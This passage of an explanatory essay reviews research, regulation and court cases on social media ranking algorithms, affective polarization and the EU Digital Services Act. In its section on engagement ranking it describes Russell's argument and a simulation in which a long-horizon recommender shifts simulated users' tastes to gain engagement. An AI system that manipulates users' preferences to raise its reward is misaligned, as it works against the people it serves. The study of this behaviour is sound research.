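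Milli and colleagues counted how often each account's tweets appeared in people's ranked feeds and subtracted how often they appeared in the same people's chronological feeds. By that measure, Elon Musk gained far more than anyone else, while news outlets were much more prominent in the chronological feeds. Subtraction favors large accounts, because an account that rises from 1,000 appearances to 1,200 gains more than one that rises from 10 to 60, even though the second has grown sixfold.

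### What outsiders can see

All of these measurements require records of what people saw. In the August 2022 essay on transparency, Stray and colleagues divide what platforms could disclose into documentation, data, code and research.

A platform can use documentation to tell users why they saw a post and what it has inferred about their interests. It can also tell the public what types of content it promotes or demotes, and when it made major changes. But readers have to take the company's word for it.

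Researchers often ask for data on what people saw (impressions) as well as how they responded (engagement), which they need to measure amplification. Releasing such data puts privacy at risk, and the data may be incomplete. For example, a large Facebook dataset of shared links turned out to lack data from about half of the company's US users.

A platform's code contains its ranking rules, but their results can't be determined from the code alone. For example, a high weight on one type of content has little effect if few people post it. The same limit applies to the ranking code that X has since published. Only research that includes experiments can answer causal questions, and the authors wanted outsiders to be able to design experiments on the platforms. They treat audits as a structured form of research that can check whether a recommender does what the company says. In 2022 they knew of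 no good example of a completed recommender audit.

Platforms have since cut back the data access they offer voluntarily. Twitter withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires some disclosure. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU population visits each month. The companies that run these services must publish assessments of the risks they pose and reports by independent auditors. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*.

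Audits now appear every year, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents do not establish whether companies keep users safe. Auditors can reach adverse findings without measuring what a ranking algorithm does. FTI Consulting, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age verification.

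Researchers have obtained little through the Act's data-access rules. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reviewed the situation at a conference in September 2026. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data, and few researchers had obtained even public data. Applicants must make a separate request for each platform and go through several rounds of review, usually ending with the Irish regulator. They also have to guess what data a company holds, because the catalogues that companies must publish are superficial. Researchers had asked for information about platforms' own experiments, which would be the best available evidence on amplification.

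In November 2026 the Commission told TikTok to change its For You feed, saying the feed risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate," according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

European data protection authorities have focused on user control. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present feeds with and without profiling equally, and to stop profiling people who choose a feed without it.

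### Recommendation in American courts

In the United States, much of the argument concerns Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student killed by Islamic State attackers in Paris argued that the law did not cover YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. The Supreme Court did not decide the point, because its ruling the same day in *Twitter v. Taamneh* left the family with little or no claim. In that case, the Court held that platforms had not aided and abetted a terrorist attack by hosting Islamic State content and using general-purpose algorithms to match it with users.

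In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed under its own content standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. It did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Later that summer, a federal appeals court used this reasoning against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The case concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge." The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not protect them, because it covers only content from others.

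A California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents has since tested the question *Moody* left open. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block the law, a ruling Masnick (2026) criticizes in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*. The judge told the companies that algorithms predicting what users will find "interesting" are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Later that month Meta asked a court to stop enforcement, saying it would otherwise have to "fundamentally transform its services," MediaPost reported in *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026).

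Many recent lawsuits argue that platforms are defective products because they are addictive. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let about 2,400 such suits continue without deciding whether Section 230 bars them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). It held only that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal of immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

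In November 2026, New York's highest court voted 4 to 3 to dismiss claims brought by survivors and victims' relatives over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo (Peltz 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). They had argued that platforms engineered to promote extreme content helped to radicalize the gunman. The majority found that the murders were not a foreseeable consequence of how Meta, Google and Reddit designed their platforms. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points out that the majority limited this reasoning to cases where the allegedly addictive features harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. A user who sues over their own addiction could still succeed.

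The courts in these cases asked whether companies had aided a crime, whose expression a recommendation is, whether a design caused an injury, and when a company may appeal. None of the rulings depended on whether a platform had "amplified" anything. In the Buffalo case, a good measure of amplification might have shown that the gunman saw more racist posts than he would have on another feed. It would not have settled the case, because the majority objected that the murders were not foreseeable.

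### Whether the law should limit reach

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, described the constitutional problems with regulating amplification in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021). The government generally may not order a platform to stop promoting lawful speech, though the platform may choose to do so. The Supreme Court has held that laws that burden speech because of its content face the same scrutiny as laws that ban it, so a content-based law gains no constitutional advantage by requiring platforms to demote posts rather than remove them.

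Her second objection is that platforms are bad at identifying illegal speech, and the threat of liability leads them to remove or demote lawful posts as a precaution. A rule about amplification would therefore suppress lawful speech too. If platforms could identify illegal posts reliably, the law might as well require them to delete those posts.

The best argument for regulation is that harm can grow with reach. A false claim about an election does more damage if a million voters see it than if a hundred do. Limiting reach is also milder than deletion, and it can work. When Facebook demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, those posts got 80% fewer views on average. Keller takes the argument seriously and sees a possible precedent in the broadcasting and cable rules that the Supreme Court has upheld. But she doubts that any current US regulator could define and administer a new category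 of lawful but restricted speech.

The argument is strongest for rules that don't depend on a post's content. A circuit breaker, for example, could slow the sharing of any post that passes a numerical limit. It would need only a count, so nobody would have to classify content or estimate what another algorithm would have done. Keller thinks such a rule might survive a constitutional challenge, though she finds privacy and competition law more promising. But it would slow an accurate emergency warning as much as a hoax.

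## Does ranking by engagement change users? Simulations, automated accounts and field experiments

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley center where Stray worked, warned that a recommender built to maximize clicks could get more of them by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable than by just showing people what they already like. On his account, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the system learns to push users toward extremes even though nobody designed it to. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

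More predictable users generate more engagement from the same posts because they choose the posts they prefer more consistently. Suppose a user sees two posts, one worth 1 unit of engagement and the other worth 0. In a common model of choice, the user picks the first with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), where β measures how consistently the user follows their own preferences. That probability is 73% when β = 1 and 98% when β = 4, so the user with β = 4 generates about a third more engagement on average.

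This incentive arises only if the system optimizes over a long period. The score from a typical value model doesn't depend on what the user will like next month. Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which can train a system to maximize a long-run reward. Even then, changing someone may increase that reward far less than finding posts that already suit them. A feed full of extreme posts wouldn't prove Russell right either, because such posts may attract clicks immediately, whether or not they change anybody.

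### Simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, 2022) simulates a recommender that can gain engagement by changing users' tastes. Those tastes are points on a circle, and all users start in the same region. The recommender repeatedly offers a selection of items, and the user picks one. The user's tastes then drift toward ones that the user expects future selections to satisfy more easily. Users choose more consistently at certain points on the circle, so the recommender gets more engagement by moving them there.

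They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximizes engagement with the next choice, with a long-sighted one, which maximizes engagement over the whole sequence. They also trained a long-sighted version with safeguards. Its reward included how well the chosen items suited both the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value of chosen items by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
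|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted with safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items users eventually chose were worth nothing by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The safeguards worked, but they reduced the long-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as "slightly lower."

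The simulation shows that the incentive can arise and that a recommender can shift tastes even without planning ahead, but not how often either happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which the system would act on the incentive. They also built in Russell's premise that some tastes make people more predictable, so the results are not evidence for it.

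### Feedback loops instead of filter bubbles

In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani recommend that researchers stop organizing their work around the three metaphors in the title. Cass Sunstein popularized "echo chamber" in 2001 and Eli Pariser "filter bubble" in 2011, and researchers have redefined the terms ever since. One team measured filter bubbles by the share of people's news-site visits that went to sites of the opposite slant. Another used the average slant of the videos YouTube recommended. The first measures what people do and the second measures what an algorithm shows them, so the results can't be compared, and neither measures what people think.

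The authors propose studying a feedback loop in which what users engage with affects what the recommender shows them, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with next. Someone who watches a few extreme videos might be shown more of them, become more sympathetic to their message and then choose to watch even more.

Unlike Russell's account, this one doesn't need a system that plans ahead, but it does need a change in what people think. Stray and colleagues ask what the problem is if a narrow feed doesn't change its users' minds. They add that the algorithm determines only how engagement affects what people see. The other two links depend on psychology and the rest of society.

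The loop can't run forever, because people have limited time and other sources of information, and many recommenders deliberately vary what they show. Its effect depends heavily on the strength of its three links, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose something raises the share of extreme videos in a feed by 10 points, and half of any change carries over at each link. The first trip around the loop adds another 1.25 points (10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the total increase settles at about 11.4. If 90% carries over at each link, it settles at about 37. The loop therefore adds little when all three links are moderate, but it could greatly change a few people for whom every link is strong.

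The multiplication also works only if the studies of each link use the same measures. A study of how feeds affect anger can't be combined with a study of how party loyalty affects clicks. This mismatch is the authors' main complaint about the existing research.

### Evidence for the separate links

Much of the evidence on how engagement affects what people see comes from automated accounts (bots). When researchers programmed bots to watch certain kinds of videos on YouTube and TikTok, the platforms recommended more of the same. Bots have no opinions, so researchers can use them to isolate the algorithm's response. But real people get bored, skip things and watch something unrelated. Stray and colleagues warn that experiments with bots that follow a fixed rule or choose at random can greatly overestimate how much extreme content a recommender shows.

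Research on how media affect thinking has mostly dealt with advertising and television. Non-personalized political advertisements seem to have little effect on how people vote, while watching more Fox News has a modest effect. The largest experiments on recommenders that the authors knew of in 2023 were Facebook's. In one, a message at the top of the feed increased voter turnout. In another, changing the emotional tone of what people saw changed the tone of what they posted.

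The small average effects are puzzling, since people form their opinions from information they get somewhere. The authors suggest that effects may be large for a few people, which an average would obscure, or may build up over years of exposure to the same themes, which a short trial would miss.

People have a weak preference for information that agrees with them, and an even weaker tendency to avoid information that doesn't. In one study, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo News readers to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. They may have gone there to see what their opponents were writing, or followed a link from a critical post. These findings are correlations, and testing whether what people think affects what they engage with would mean changing their views and then tracking what they click on, which is difficult and can be unethical.

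Stray and colleagues concluded that each link probably exists in some form, though the effects may be small and vary with context. They knew of no study that covered the whole loop with real users of a recommender.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on real feeds. In one, with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). People saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization (dislike of people who support the opposing party).

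The project also included the trial of a chronological feed that reduced time spent on Facebook and Instagram. Participants saw quite different political content, but their polarization and political attitudes didn't detectably change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of its effects if those effects persist. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also measure what happens when people switch the algorithm on.

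Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 SD. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, although three times as many people took part in that arm of the trial. Neither change altered affective polarization.

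Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the asymmetry. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and someone who later turns it off still follows those accounts. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. But people who had originally chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

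### Changing what the feed contains

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, directly changed how much hostile political content people saw. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the researchers moved hostile posts down the feeds of some participants and inserted extra ones into the feeds of others. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

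People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06). The two effects were similar in size even though one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls and the other only 23% more. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant emotional effect in the survey afterward.

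They found no significant change in engagement either, but the trial could have missed changes that matter to a company. People who were shown extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% for their control group, and even this difference wasn't significant.

Stray then led a longer trial, and Thorburn helped to build one of the rankings it tested, Diverse Approval. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), by Stray, Baker and colleagues, describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. Each alternative changed participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The experiment ran for six months from September 2024, but participants had used their new ranking for only three to four months when they took the last survey.

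| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
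| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankings, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05). Only Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had significant effects individually. People felt about 40 degrees warmer toward their own party than toward the other, on average, and this gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, though that change by itself was not significant at the usual threshold. The project's blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, compares it with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's trial, but Piccardi and colleagues reported only warmth toward the other party, so the two numbers measure different things. Part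 of the narrowing in the newer trial came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which is less clearly an improvement.

The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The researchers had ten main outcomes, and the polarization result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Among people who hadn't used X before the trial, the estimate was −0.015 SD and not significant, so the evidence that the effect extends to Facebook and Reddit is even weaker. Empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD).

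The claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarization "without sacrificing engagement" fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site, so a platform would not consider these changes small. The paper presents them as averages over all five rankings, but they almost exactly match its separate estimates for the two bridging rankings, possibly because those two started a month before the others. A simple average of the five results for X is an increase of only 0.13 minutes.

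The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts this kind of ranking, because the trial couldn't change feeds on phones, people who are less polarized share less polarizing material, and creators would adapt to the new incentives. Creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards. Several team members are now building similar feeds for Bluesky users.

### Which links the trials tested

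In their 2023 essay, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani outlined what a test of the whole loop would involve, using the example of a video platform that might be pushing people toward violent extremism. Researchers would first settle on three measures: how often users watch extreme videos when offered them, how extreme their recommendations are, and how much sympathy for violent radicalization they express in a survey. They would then run three experiments on real users, each for perhaps six months:

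- A browser extension watches extreme videos in the background, and the researchers check whether the recommendations become more extreme.
- The researchers make people's feeds less extreme and survey them before and after. (Making feeds more extreme would raise ethical problems.)
- The researchers observe whether people whose views have softened go on to choose less extreme videos.

The field trials mostly resemble the second experiment. None artificially raised real users' engagement to see how the recommendations would change. Gauthier and colleagues found part of a feedback loop, in which people followed accounts the algorithm had shown them and so saw more of those accounts, but this can happen without anyone changing their mind.

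The effect of what people think on what they engage with is still the least tested. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions, but the team left the analysis of engagement with political and toxic posts to a companion study. Those data may not isolate this effect, because people with a different feed also have different posts to choose from. A cleaner test would restore the original feed and see whether people whose views had softened now chose different posts.

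### Why the results differ

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the most likely reason its result differs from Meta's is that it tested different algorithms. The Meta experiments changed the order or the sources of posts, whereas the later trials selected posts for their tone and content. This is plausible, but Nyhan and colleagues also reduced uncivil language and saw no change in polarization. The amount of political content users saw may matter too. Political news and information made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw in 2020, while about a third of the posts in Piccardi's trial concerned politics or social issues. Piccardi and colleagues had excluded people whose feeds contained very little of either. An effect of 0.03 SD is also small enough that one good trial could detect it and another miss it.

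People kept following the same accounts after switching X's algorithm off, which may explain why their opinions didn't change. It doesn't explain why affective polarization also didn't change when people switched the algorithm on. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may need more than a few weeks to shift. But Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings toward the other party in one week, so duration can't be the whole explanation. They deliberately changed the amount of hostile content, whereas switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once.

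None of the successful interventions shows that ranking by engagement had made people more polarized. Adding good news coverage to a feed could improve relations between the parties even if the platform's own ranking had done no harm. To measure any harm, researchers have to compare the platform's ranking with a suitable baseline. The trials that used a chronological feed as the baseline, on Facebook, Instagram and X, found no effect on affective polarization. Milli and colleagues did find that ranking by engagement worsened feelings toward political opponents, but they measured only immediate reactions to tweets.

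The shift to the right on X is the best evidence in these trials that a platform's own ranking changes what people think, but the shift reflects X's whole algorithm, not just its optimization for engagement. In Piccardi's trial, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement would therefore have promoted the hostile posts mainly because they were political.

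None of these trials tested Russell's more specific claim. To test it, researchers would have to measure whether users became easier to predict, and whether a recommender trained on long-run engagement changed them more than one trained on short-term engagement.
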